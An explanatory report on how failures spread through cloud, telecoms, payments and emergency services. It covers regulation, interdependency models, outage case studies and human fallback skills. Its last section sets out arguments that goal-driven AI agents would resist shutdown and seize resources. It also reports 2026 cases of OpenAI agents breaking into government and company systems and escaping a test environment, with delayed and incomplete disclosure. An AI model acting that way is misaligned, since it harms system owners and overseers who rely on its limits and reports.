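The 0.2% is only an illustration. Suppliers publish reports on their major outages, but most firms say little about their own, so outsiders can't easily compare the two. The separate systems would also not be fully independent. In 2024, many organizations that ran their own servers had them crash on the same morning because they all used CrowdStrike's security software.

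### Whether using several clouds helps

A firm can keep a complete working copy of its service with a second cloud supplier. If each cloud fails on 0.2% of days, independently of the other, and the switch between them always works, the service stops about once in 250,000 days. If the switch fails one time in ten, the service stops about once in 5,000 days, a tenth as often as with a single cloud.

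Many firms that use two clouds don't have this protection, because they put different parts of their work in each. A shop that keeps its website with Amazon and its stock records with Microsoft may need both to make a sale. It would then stop on about 0.4% of days, twice as often as with one supplier. CRN's *Microsoft's Eight-Hour Azure Outage* reports that Microsoft's Azure cloud went down for eight hours in October 2025, the week after an Amazon outage. A firm that needed both clouds could have stopped twice, but full copies in each could have kept it running through both outages.

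Full copies are expensive. A payment company has to make sure that both copies agree on every balance, or a customer might spend the same money twice. Form3, which processes payments for banks, runs its services on several clouds at once, according to *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026). That makes more sense for a company whose whole business is payments than for a small police force.

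Customers also could not all switch providers at once. By Synergy's figures, Amazon's cloud business is over a third larger than Microsoft's, so Microsoft could not absorb all of Amazon's customers in an afternoon. The Teams switch in November 2026 showed on a smaller scale that moving to a backup can help overload it.

Running a service in more than one zone of the same cloud is a cheaper first step. A power failure disabled one of Google's three London zones in October 2026 and disrupted services at HSBC, Lloyds, Revolut and Royal Mail, Haranas reports. In May, overheating in one of Amazon's six Virginia zones stopped core functions at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase for more than five hours. The other zones were still working in both cases, which suggests that some customers, or the services they rented, relied too heavily on one zone. A second zone would not have protected customers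 from CrowdStrike's file or Amazon's missing address, because those faults were in software that the zones shared.

### What regulators can order

Financial regulators have gone furthest in overseeing shared suppliers. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025, and the European authorities have designated 19 suppliers as critical under it. Britain's first four designations of what it calls critical third parties took effect on 13 July 2026 and cover units of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle. On 17 November the Treasury added five more: the asset manager BlackRock, the data company Bloomberg, and Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, which provide payment and other financial software. Many institutions use BlackRock's Aladdin platform to help manage investments, so it is also relevant to the risk that investors with similar tools will act alike.

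| | EU, under DORA | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Can regulators demand information and inspect? | Yes | Yes |
| Can they order a supplier to fix a weakness? | No; they make recommendations, and the supplier must say whether it will follow them | Yes, through binding rules and directions |
| Can they fine it? | Only to make it cooperate with an investigation, at up to 1% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay | No; they can censure it publicly |
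| Can they stop financial firms from using it? | Yes, as a last resort | Yes |

The last of these powers would be hard to use. A bank that has spent years moving its systems to Amazon can't leave in a week, so a ban could cause the disruption regulators want to prevent. Their powers over testing and information are probably more useful. UK rules require a critical third party to test how it would cope with a severe disruption and to report serious incidents, which gives regulators a view across many banks that no single bank has.

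The British rules cover only the services on which the financial system relies, according to the National Law Review (2026). They protect a hospital or police force that uses the same cloud only indirectly, when a repair made for banks benefits everyone. Banks remain responsible for the risks from their suppliers. Microsoft's email failed four months after the company came under British oversight, but that is too soon to judge the rules, which may not cover ordinary office email.

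Neither list includes OpenAI or Anthropic. Google and Amazon develop AI models, but regulators designated their cloud businesses. The three largest clouds also sell access to other developers' models. A bank that uses Anthropic's Claude through Amazon therefore buys directly from a designated company, but the company that trains and changes the model is outside the regime. Regulators oversee the model only if they treat Amazon's AI service as one the financial system relies on.

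The developer of an AI model knows its weaknesses and the bank knows how it will use the model, but neither has complete information. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) argues that regulation should therefore extend to companies along the AI supply chain, with the bank still bearing the main responsibility. British law doesn't limit the number of critical third parties, so the Treasury could designate a model developer as one without a new act of Parliament. The Treasury would need to conclude that the developer's failure could threaten the financial system. That would be hard to show for a model that drafts emails, but easier for one that many banks used to approve payments.

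## How a failure passes from one sector to another

Financial regulators can inspect the suppliers that banks share, but not the electricity and telephone companies that banks' customers also rely on. A fault at a telephone company can stop a shop from taking cards even when the bank, the card network and their cloud suppliers are working normally.

Petit and Lewis (2015) distinguish a dependency, which runs one way, from an interdependency, in which each service relies on the other. For example, police radios need electricity, but power stations can run without them. Electricity and communications are interdependent, because phone masts need power and grid operators need communications networks to send instructions to distant equipment.

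### Four kinds of interdependency

Steven Rinaldi, James Peerenboom and Terrence Kelly set out the usual four kinds of dependency between sectors in a 2001 article, which Penn State World Campus excerpts for a course. The table applies these four kinds to the sectors covered so far.

| Kind | How the failure passes | Example | What weakens the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | One service stops supplying something material that the other needs | Communications: a phone mast loses mains power | A battery or generator |
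| Cyber | One service stops supplying information | Law enforcement: an officer cannot check a number plate because the mobile network is down | A second network, or a recent copy of the list in the car |
| Geographic | One event damages both because they are close together | Emergency response: the Daejeon battery fire stopped the rescue service's location tracking along with hundreds of other government systems | A second site |
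| Logical | Some other mechanism, often a human decision, connects them | Finance: people who hear about a phone outage withdraw cash in case cards fail, and the cash machines run out | Prompt public information |

The kinds of interdependency can overlap. A card terminal needs both power and a connection, so a battery alone will not keep it working. Geographic interdependency is a slightly misleading name, because the systems need not affect each other. Rinaldi and his co-authors give the example of a power line and a fibre-optic cable under the same bridge. If the bridge collapses, both fail from the same cause, which is called a common-mode failure.

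One failed cyber link can disrupt several sectors at once. The failure of the Galaxy 4 satellite in 1998 disrupted pagers, cash machines, card sales, market trades and contact with emergency medical services, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Interdependencies in Civil Infrastructure Systems* (2002).

### Adding up the losses

The best-known method for estimating such effects is the inoperability input-output model, which Haimes, Horowitz and colleagues (2005), in *Inoperability Input-Output Model for Interdependent Infrastructure Sectors*, describe in detail. It adapts the economist Wassily Leontief's method for tracing what each industry buys from the others. Inoperability is the share of a sector's normal service that it has lost, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The model is:

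q = A∗ q + c∗

Here q is the list of final losses and c∗ is the list of direct losses, before anything spreads. Each coefficient in the table A∗ gives the loss that one sector suffers per unit of another's loss. The stars are part of the names.

Suppose a fault directly removes 30% of communications. Finance depends on communications by 0.4, emergency response depends on communications by 0.5, and communications depend on finance by 0.1, perhaps because suppliers want payment. These numbers are made up. The three equations are:

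- Communications loss = 0.3 + 0.1 × finance loss
- Finance loss = 0.4 × communications loss
- Emergency response loss = 0.5 × communications loss

Substituting the second equation into the first gives a communications loss of 0.3 + 0.04 × itself, which is 0.3 ÷ 0.96, or about 31%. Finance then loses 12.5% and emergency response about 16%. For any number of sectors, a computer can do the same calculation in one step:

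q = (I − A∗)⁻¹ c∗

where I is the identity matrix, the table equivalent of the number 1.

The model can also help compare remedies. If banks halve their dependence on communications to 0.2, the loss to finance falls to about 6%, but communications still lose almost 31%. Backup connections for banks would therefore reduce the banks' losses but barely help the telephone network.

The hardest part is finding the coefficients. Haimes and colleagues can draw on official statistics about trade between industries, which cover the whole economy, but spending is a poor measure of dependence. A shop's phone bill may be 1% of its costs, but the shop may be unable to take card payments without a connection. *Resilience of critical structures, infrastructures and communities* (2022) instead defines each coefficient as the influence of one infrastructure on another. This is closer to what an emergency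 planner wants to know, but ordinary economic statistics do not record it.

The model is also linear, so doubling the direct loss always doubles the final loss. In the example, a total loss of communications would give a final loss of 104%, which is impossible. Real services often behave differently. A control room with ten phone lines may cope well if one fails but badly if five do.

### Why coupled networks can collapse suddenly

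A different kind of model represents the connections inside each sector. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009; published in *Nature* in 2010) describes two networks that depend on each other, such as power stations and the computers that control them. Each station powers one computer, and that computer controls the station. Within each network, links join the members, or nodes, at random. A node works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the largest surviving cluster of its own network.

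Suppose an accident removes some of the power stations. The failure spreads in rounds:

1. The computers that relied on those stations stop.
2. Their loss breaks up the computer network. Computers cut off from the main cluster stop too, and so do the stations they control.
3. The power network loses more stations, which cuts off others, and the process repeats until nothing else fails.

In a single network averaging k links per node, the main cluster disappears when the share of nodes left after the accident falls to 1/k. In two coupled networks, it disappears at 2.4554/k. With an average of four links per node, a single network can lose 75% of its nodes before it collapses, but a coupled pair only about 39%. The table gives results calculated from the paper's equations.

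| Nodes removed at the start | Still working: single network | Still working: each coupled network |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 35% | 59% | 46% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 40% | 53% | Almost none |
| 70% | 9% | Almost none |

The single network shrinks gradually towards zero. The coupled networks still have about 31% of their nodes working just before the threshold, and almost none just after it. An operator who expected the next small loss to do about as much harm as the last would get no warning of the collapse.

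A single network with a few large hubs usually survives random failures well, because most failures hit minor nodes. Hubs offer less protection when two networks depend on each other, because a hub in one may rely on a poorly connected node in the other and fail when that node is cut off.

### When coupling helps

Real power failures spread differently from those in Buldyrev and colleagues' model. When a line fails, its current shifts to other lines, sometimes hundreds of miles away, and may overload them. If communications are working, a control centre can see an overload and stop the process by reducing supply or demand before the line fails. The model includes the harm from losing a connection but omits the benefit of having one.

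Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, which a journal published in 2017, included both. They used a model of the Polish grid with 2,383 nodes and paired it with a communications network of similar shape. They then removed 5% of the nodes at random and let a control centre respond once every simulated minute. They tried three versions:

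- **Ideal:** communications keep working on batteries when the power fails.
- **Non-ideal:** communications may fail where power is lost, but power equipment keeps running without them.
- **Vulnerable:** power equipment also stops as soon as its communications fail.

In the ideal and non-ideal versions, the grid became more robust as more of it was connected to the control centre. In the vulnerable version it became less robust, though only slightly by one of the paper's measures. Korkali and colleagues consider that version extreme because engineers normally design power equipment to avoid it.

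The two papers are therefore compatible. Both find that coupling does harm if a power station stops as soon as its computer does, and Buldyrev and colleagues assume that stations always stop this way. Whether a real station does depends on how it was designed, which an engineer can check one station at a time.

Korkali and colleagues' grid model calculates how power flows along lines but assumes that the voltage stays at its normal level everywhere. This simplification matters for the Iberian case below.

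### Rogers, July 2022

Rogers, one of Canada's largest telecoms companies, lost its network at 4:58 am Eastern time on Friday 8 July 2022. Service returned gradually until 7 am the next day. More than 12 million customers lost mobile, home phone or internet service, according to Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), an independent review for Canada's communications regulator, the CRTC.

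Rogers was in the sixth phase of a seven-phase upgrade. While tidying up the settings of some routers, staff deleted a filter that limited how much routing information those routers passed on. The core routers had no limit on how much they accepted, so the excess overwhelmed them and they crashed within minutes. Mobile and fixed-line services shared the same core, so customers could not switch from one to the other.

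Rogers had rated the upgrade as high risk. After the earlier phases went well, its risk-assessment algorithm lowered the rating for the sixth phase to low, so staff did not have to test the change in a laboratory or get senior approval. The sixth phase changed something different, so the success of the first five was weak evidence about it. Xona Partners do not describe the algorithm as a learned model, and the crash came from an ordinary configuration error.

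The failure reached finance through Interac, which runs Canada's debit card network and relied on Rogers for its connections. Shops across the country could not take debit cards, even if they used another internet provider. CKPG Today's *House of Commons industry committee to discuss investigating Rogers outage* (2022) reports that the outage also disabled cash machines and blocked 911 calls in some cities. The 911 calls failed because Rogers's masts were still transmitting after its core network had failed, and a phone that can still detect its own network may not try another. Optus customers in Australia later had similar trouble.

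Rogers staff took about 14 hours to find the cause. They could not reach the routers remotely or read their error logs, and the company had made several other changes that night, so they did not know which one to reverse. Many of them used Rogers phones, so the company had to send SIM cards from rival networks to its sites so that its engineers could talk to one another.

The inoperability model would have described this outage poorly. The monitoring group NetBlocks estimated that Canada lost about a quarter of its internet connectivity. With the made-up coefficients used earlier, the model turns a direct loss of 25% into a loss of about 10% in finance and 13% in emergency response. But debit purchases stopped almost completely, while shops with another provider could still take credit cards. An average of 10% might have been right for finance as a whole, but it would not have helped someone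 who had only a debit card. To predict the failure, a modeller would have needed to treat Interac as a separate sector and know who supplied its connections.

The network models fit the Rogers outage somewhat better. The core collapsed all at once, as Buldyrev and colleagues' model would suggest, but the cause was a flood of data rather than the network breaking into pieces. Rogers lost its management network along with the core, much as in the vulnerable version of Korkali and colleagues' model.

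Canada's industry minister told a House of Commons committee (2022) that he had given the telecoms companies 60 days to agree on emergency roaming, mutual assistance and a plan for informing the public. Rogers has since limited the routing information its core will accept and built a separate management network. It also decided to give mobile and fixed-line services separate cores, but had not finished that work when Xona Partners reported. Xona Partners recommended testing roaming with the masts on and the core off, because 911 calls had failed under those conditions.

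### The Iberian blackout, April 2025

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost almost all their electricity on 28 April 2025. An expert panel set up by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, published its reconstruction of the blackout that October. The table combines that reconstruction with Cloudflare's measurements of internet traffic.

| Spanish time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A fault near Granada disconnects about 355 MW of generation |
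| 12:33:16 to 12:33:18 | More power plants disconnect, mostly solar and wind; the total passes 2,000 MW |
| 12:33:21 | Protection systems cut the main lines to France |
| 12:33:24 | The Spanish and Portuguese grids have collapsed |
| About 17:30 | Internet traffic is about 80% below the previous week's level in Spain and 90% below in Portugal |
| 00:22 on 29 April | Portugal's transmission grid is working again |
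| About 04:00 | Spain's transmission grid is working again |

The cause was excessive voltage. Power plants disconnect automatically when the voltage gets too high, to protect their equipment. Some of these plants had been helping to hold the voltage down, so when they disconnected it rose further and more plants disconnected. The sequence took 27 seconds. The panel's account does not involve a learned model.

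Communications failed much more slowly. Cloudflare found that traffic immediately fell by about 60% in Spain and 50% in Portugal, probably because home and office routers had lost power. Traffic then kept falling for hours as the batteries in phone masts ran down. These figures overstate the damage to the networks, since someone whose laptop has no power sends no traffic even if the nearest mast is working.

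Both failures disrupted payments. Shops without backup power could not use their tills from 12:33. Battery-powered card terminals could keep working until the local masts failed. Most cash machines were also off, and people with no cash at home struggled to buy food or a bus ticket.

The standard inoperability model does not include time, so it would not have shown this delay. Suppose half the masts in a town have two hours of battery and the other half have six. If power returns after one hour, nobody loses mobile service. After three hours without power, half the masts are down, and after seven hours all of them are. The coefficient that links communications to electricity therefore rises from 0 to 0.5 to 1 within seven hours. A dynamic version of the model by Haimes and colleagues follows recovery over time, but a planner would still need to know how long each battery lasts.

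The speed of the grid's collapse resembles Buldyrev and colleagues' result, but coupling between power and communications cannot explain it, because the collapse was over before any working phone-mast battery would have run down. Korkali and colleagues' more realistic model corrects the earlier one, but it would also have failed here because it holds voltage constant, and the blackout was a chain reaction of rising voltage.

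### Why the estimates differ so much

Economic forecasts for blackouts vary even more widely. Sprintson and Oughton (2025), in *Assessing the Sensitivities of Input-Output Methods*, applied three models to the same American blackouts. These are their estimates of the indirect losses within the United States from the Texas blackouts of February 2021:

| Model | Estimated loss |
|---|---|
| Inoperability | $45 million to $130 million |
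| Leontief and Ghosh, which traces effects on both suppliers and customers | $118 million to $340 million |
| Critical input, which assumes that output falls in proportion to the electricity lost | $5.8 billion to $16.8 billion |

The highest estimates are about 130 times the lowest from the same data. Most of that gap comes from different assumptions about what a firm does without power. In Sprintson and Oughton's version, the inoperability model counts only effects that pass back to suppliers, so it largely leaves out the lost production of a factory that has to stop. In the critical input model, the factory stops, has no generator and can't catch up at the weekend. The range within each row comes from using three measures of the outage: households without power, electricity not delivered, and the loss of light seen by satellites.

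These estimates are hard to check against actual losses. An earlier study, which also used an inoperability model, put the Texas loss at $664 million, at least five times Sprintson and Oughton's figures. For two other storms, they had so little direct evidence that they compared their results with estimates for similar disasters. The cost of the Iberian blackout is also hard to verify. Spain's main employers' association put it at about €1.6 billion, while analysts at the bank RBC estimated €2.25 billion to €4.5 billion.

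Alderson (2025), who directs a centre for infrastructure defence at the US Naval Postgraduate School, told a workshop that the field was "getting stuck in" modelling these interactions and needed different mathematics. He may be right, but different mathematics would still need data, which are scarce. Large failures are rare, and operators usually change the network afterwards, so the next one happens in a different system. Companies also have commercial and security reasons to keep details private. The CRTC at first published only the executive summary of the Rogers review, two years after the outage. Rogers had designated parts of the full report confidential, and consumer groups had to ask for them, according to the CRTC's *Telecom* staff letter (2024).

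Even the length of an outage can be uncertain. CKPG Today reported that the Rogers outage lasted more than 15 hours, while the times given by Xona Partners put it at 26. Both figures are defensible, because some customers got their service back long before others. Each sector also keeps its own records. A telephone company records when its masts failed, a bank records when payments dropped, and an emergency call centre records only the calls that reached it. If regulators collected these figures hour by hour for the same towns, researchers could measure how much of one sector's loss followed from another's, and how long the batteries had delayed it.

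## What happens when people have to take over

Batteries and spare routes give staff time to repair the fault or keep the service going by hand. Working by hand can fail because staff have lost the skill or there are too few of them. Some decisions are also made too fast for anyone to take over.

### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the classic account of the problem, covers industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers automate a plant partly because they think its operators are slow and unreliable. But they can automate only the tasks they know how to specify, so the operator is left with the rest, usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

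An operator who has only watched a plant run for months loses the fine timing needed to keep it steady. Knowledge of how the plant works fades too, because people remember best what they use often. The operator also has no feel for the plant's present state. Operators of manual plants used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that feel, but there may be no time for this in an emergency. And because the operator takes over when something has already gone wrong, the job needs more skill than usual.

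Watching is also difficult. Experiments had shown that even motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happens. Designers add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. Automation can also hide a developing fault. For example, a telephone network that reroutes calls around dead links may seem to work normally until the last good link is full. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

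Her final irony is that operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice. She also expected the problem to appear late, because the first people to supervise an automated plant had once run it by hand and their successors would lack that experience. A control room whose older dispatchers learned to work from cards could face the same problem when they retire.

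### Following a machine that is wrong

A person has to recognise that a machine is wrong before overruling it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast scans, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. This suggests that experience gives only partial protection against wrong suggestions, though the figures don't show how the radiologists would have done without any suggestion.

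Even people who notice a fault may not respond to it correctly. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) gave 16 airline pilots a faulty altimeter in a Boeing 747 simulator. All 16 remarked that something was wrong, but 12 still followed the instrument until they were more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude, although another altimeter was correct. Those 12 included all five pilots who never checked the other altimeter and seven of the 11 who did.

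In the trial that Blomberg and colleagues ran in Copenhagen, a few dispatchers made the opposite mistake and failed to recognise a cardiac arrest even after a correct alert. Following every alert would also have drawbacks. ILCOR (2024), a review by an international resuscitation body, covers 918 cardiac arrests among the city's emergency calls in 2014. A model applied to those calls detected 84.1% of the arrests, compared with 72.5% for dispatchers, but raised more false alarms. By a rough calculation, following it on every call would have caught about 106 more arrests and caused about 1,600 more false alarms. That could be worthwhile if ambulances are available, but not if other patients would have to wait for them.

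### Whether skills fade

The 16 pilots tested by Casner and colleagues could mostly still fly by hand, although only two said they ever practised with all the main aids switched off. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires. Without the computer that normally tracks the route, seven misjudged the point where they had to abandon the landing, and six then flew the wrong heading. Only one pilot completed the navigation exercise without a significant error. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors. But the researchers tested each pilot only once, so they could not show how much skill the pilots had lost or whether automation was the cause.

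*Flying the Needles* (2016) reports a test of 126 airline pilots flying a manual approach. Long-haul crews, who make few flights a month, flew it less accurately than short-haul crews. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did.

The best-known evidence on AI comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors who examine the bowel with a camera at four Polish clinics. In late 2021 the clinics introduced AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen, but they switched it off on some days. In the three months before they had AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without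 AI.

Changes in the doctors' workload or patients may have affected this comparison. Poland suspended its screening programme during the study, which freed the clinics to see other patients, and the number of examinations nearly doubled. Detection with the AI switched on was 25.3%, also below the earlier rate. Lost skill could explain both falls if it affected the doctors even when they had the AI's help, but so could a change in workload or patients.

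Later studies found no clear loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used AI. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before they had the AI and 27.2% after they stopped using it, a difference that could be due to chance. Less experienced doctors improved while they had the AI, but were not significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start. The results are consistent with a small loss of skill, but hard to reconcile with one as large as the Polish figures suggest. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, describes a three-year study at a single centre that also found no decline, though the study team included developers of the AI.

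Skill loss is therefore a reasonable worry but not an established result of using AI. The table shows how far these findings might apply to people who run essential services.

| Group | Closest finding | Why it might not apply |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatchers | Pilots lost track of their position without the computer; a dispatcher on paper has to keep track of every crew | Dispatchers talk to callers all day, so they keep that part of their skill |
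| Traders | Pilots with little recent practice flew less accurately; a trader who uses execution algorithms seldom works a large order by hand | A trader can often stop and wait, which a pilot cannot |
| Network engineers | Pilots noticed a faulty instrument but often did not resolve the problem; engineers face conflicting readings in a large outage | Engineers work in teams and deal with real faults more often, although repair software now fixes many of the easy ones |

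No published study seems to have measured whether any of these three groups loses skill after years of working with automation. Dispatchers would be fairly simple to test directly. A control room could have them handle the same simulated incidents on paper every year and record how many crews they lost track of.

### Too much work for the people available

Even skilled staff can be too few to keep up. Suppose a bank holds suspicious payments for checking, and the software that decides on them fails, so staff have to decide instead. Each hour 100 cases arrive and staff can handle 40, so the backlog grows by 60 an hour and reaches 360 after six hours. The restored software can handle 130 cases an hour, but 100 new ones still arrive, so the backlog shrinks by only 30 an hour. Clearing it takes another 12 hours, which means a six-hour failure disrupts payments for 18 hours.

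The general formula is:

Hours to clear = hours of outage × (arrivals − manual rate) ÷ (restored rate − arrivals)

The table shows what happens when one part of the example changes.

| Change | Cases waiting after six hours | Further hours to clear them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 360 | 12 |
| Staff work 25% faster | 300 | 10 |
| Twice as many staff | 120 | 4 |
| Restored system handles only 110 an hour | 360 | 36 |
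| Staff keep working by hand after the system returns | 360 | About 5 |

Better training helps less here than adding staff or spare system capacity. A bank that runs its software close to its limit to save money will recover slowly, even if its staff are skilled. The improvement in the last row may be the cheapest, since those staff are already at work.

Emergency calls can't wait in a queue like this. Control rooms have to pick out the most urgent ones, and people who wait too long ring again, as they did in London in 1992.

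### Working on paper

Emergency services have fallen back on paper and phone calls when their dispatch systems failed. London's ambulance dispatch software failed for nearly five hours on New Year's Day 2017, one of the busiest nights of the year, and staff logged calls with pen and paper. In Baltimore in March 2018, an attack took dispatch software out of use for about 17 hours, and call-takers passed details to dispatchers by phone. After a ransomware attack in September 2022, dispatchers in Suffolk County, New York, wrote down emergency calls by hand for weeks. Public accounts rarely compare response times with those on a normal day, so it is hard to tell how much harm these failures did.

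Finance has manual fallbacks too, at least for work that follows a trade. In January 2023, an attack on the software company ION forced brokers to process some derivatives trades by hand. They could not send regulators accurate data on time, and the CFTC, the US derivatives regulator, stopped publishing its weekly report on traders' positions for about three weeks. That November, another attack cut off the US arm of the Chinese bank ICBC from systems it used to settle trades in US government debt. Bloomberg reported that a messenger carried settlement details across Manhattan on a USB stick. Manual methods like these can work for a few large trades, but not for millions of card payments.

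Using paper also creates work for later, because staff have to enter the records once the computer is running again. While the software is working, a control room has to keep printed maps, blank forms and a list of crews and phone numbers up to date.

### Drills and the rules behind them

Financial firms have some of the most detailed duties to prepare. Shelby explains that British firms must identify their important services, list what each relies on, and show that they can stay within their impact tolerances during a severe but plausible disruption. The transition period for these rules ended in 2025. The EU's DORA requires most financial firms to test the systems behind their critical functions at least once a year. In the United States, Regulation SCI requires exchanges to test their backup arrangements with key members every year.

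A firm can meet some of these duties without anybody doing the work by hand. British rules let firms choose the type of test, which can be a discussion around a table. Shelby calls a manual fallback "fictional" unless the firm staffs it, keeps people who can do the work without the AI, and exercises it often enough. A bank with an AI assistant for customers might cite its call centre as the fallback, then cut the call centre's staff because the assistant works well. Another might replace its payment-monitoring rules with a learned model and delete the rules, leaving no fallback.

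The length of an outage can also make a fallback look better than it was. If the bank in the backlog example had set an eight-hour limit on downtime, its six-hour failure would have been within the limit, even though the backlog took 18 hours to clear. A limit on how long any payment may wait would be more useful to customers.

There is little good evidence that drills work. Pilots in Casner and colleagues' study who said they had practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings did no better than the others. The researchers suggest that airlines may rehearse the same few familiar failures. An experiment by Annemarie Landman and colleagues, *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events* (2018), supports that explanation. Among its 20 pilots, those who had trained on varied, unpredictable problems did better in a surprise test than those whose training was predictable.

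Facebook regularly holds "storm drills", in which it takes a service or a whole data centre offline. After its 2021 outage, the company said these drills had helped engineers bring services back without overloading them. But it had never rehearsed losing the network that links all its data centres, which is what failed that day. This is the company's own account and has no comparison group, though it fits the pilots' results. People seem to get better at handling the kinds of failure they have practised, so the choice of scenario matters as much as how often they practise.

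Bainbridge similarly argued that operators can't rehearse an unknown fault, but they can practise solving problems with the information they have. She thought written procedures were not enough, because they can't cover every case and the operator has to fill the gaps. In 2023, BT's staff had poor instructions even for moving 999 calls to the backup. A short drill could have exposed this problem. A drill can also measure how many cases staff can handle in an hour, which a manager needs to know before relying on the fallback.

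### Decisions too fast for anyone

Training does not help when the harm is done before a person can react. Knight Capital's faulty router made nearly 1,500 trades a second. Even if a supervisor had recognised the problem and stopped the router within one minute, it would already have made almost 90,000 trades. Extra staff, however many, could not have chosen those orders by hand, so the only useful fallback was to stop the router.

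For such cases, Bainbridge advised that a process should shut itself down if doing so is cheap and simple. A process that can fail within seconds and can't safely stop needs a reliable automatic response, whatever that costs. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge said they should not build the process.

Trading mostly belongs in the first group, which is why exchanges use circuit breakers. Before trading restarts, staff still have to find out which orders have gone through.

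A bank needs to decide in advance how it will handle payments if it has to stop its card-fraud filter, because no one will have time to decide while customers are waiting at the till. It can approve every payment and accept more fraud, decline every payment and leave customers unable to use their cards, or switch to a few simple rules, such as approving only small purchases.

Emergency call routing has to keep working while engineers look for a fault, so it needs a second router that takes over automatically and runs different software from the first. Staff can't switch routers by hand in the seconds a caller will wait, but they can test the switch beforehand, on a quiet night with extra call-takers ready.

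## AI agents and attackers inside infrastructure

Most of the failures described so far were accidents that ended once engineers dealt with the faulty router, file or chiller. An intruder who can give instructions to the same systems could do similar damage on purpose and change tactics as staff tried to undo it. AI agents make such intrusions faster and easier for criminals. In 2026, some agents also got into outside systems without anyone telling them to.

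### Why an agent would not need its own machines

A hostile or misdirected AI system could do harm without robots or weapons. Eshelman and Derrick describe a goal-driven agent as software with a goal, sensors that bring in information, and effectors that it uses to change its surroundings. Networked services already provide both sensors and effectors. Software with the right access can move money through a bank's payment system and route calls through a phone company's control plane. It can also use a dispatch program to send out ambulance crews, who would drive to the address on the screen without knowing who or what had entered it.

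An agent with a harmless goal might still seek such access. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that resources help with almost any goal, and that an agent can't achieve its goal once someone has switched it off. Without special precautions, he expected goal-driven systems to resist shutdown and acquire resources regardless of anyone else's safety. Eshelman and Derrick apply his four "drives" to infrastructure:

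- **Efficiency.** The agent shuts down a power grid that it doesn't need but people do.
- **Avoiding losses.** It locks people out of servers that it uses or expects to use.
- **Acquiring resources.** It manipulates a financial market to pay for communications capacity.
- **Increasing utility.** It runs simulations to find better ways of reaching its goal.

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) accept that resources can be useful for many goals, but add that whether a system seeks them depends on its design and constraints. In an imagined example, a card-fraud filter scores payments and cannot plan, so Omohundro's argument about resource-seeking does not apply to it. The argument is more likely to apply to an agent that plans over many steps, and such an agent might interfere with the filter.

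Access also comes in degrees. Someone who can read a phone company's call records can't necessarily reroute its calls, and an agent that gets into a bank's public website may still be unable to reach its payment system.

### What OpenAI's agents did

On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from Australia's health statistics agency. It then got into a portal that provides statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in parliament, reports that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The agent read parts of the portal's internal files and settings and created a small test file on the server.

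The known harm was small. OpenAI said the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but that the company had found no evidence of access to patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, had not noticed the intrusion. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, after a review of past agent runs, but did not tell the agency until 10 September. The company's email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff saw it about 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening, nearly 13 weeks after the intrusion.

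Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would also look at why government systems had missed the breach. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later agreed that the breach might not have come to light without the company's email. By then, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government websites, some of it non-public, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

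A more serious intrusion in July affected Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models with reduced safeguards. OpenAI says the models communicated through unauthorised channels, reached the internet and got into other companies' systems. Scientific American reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI admitted responsibility, and that Hugging Face said its own AI had been integral to detecting it. OpenAI then found that its models had affected more outside services than it had first reported, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026). California sued OpenAI in November, alleging inadequate safeguards and misleading statements about safety. OpenAI rejects the allegations, according to Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026).

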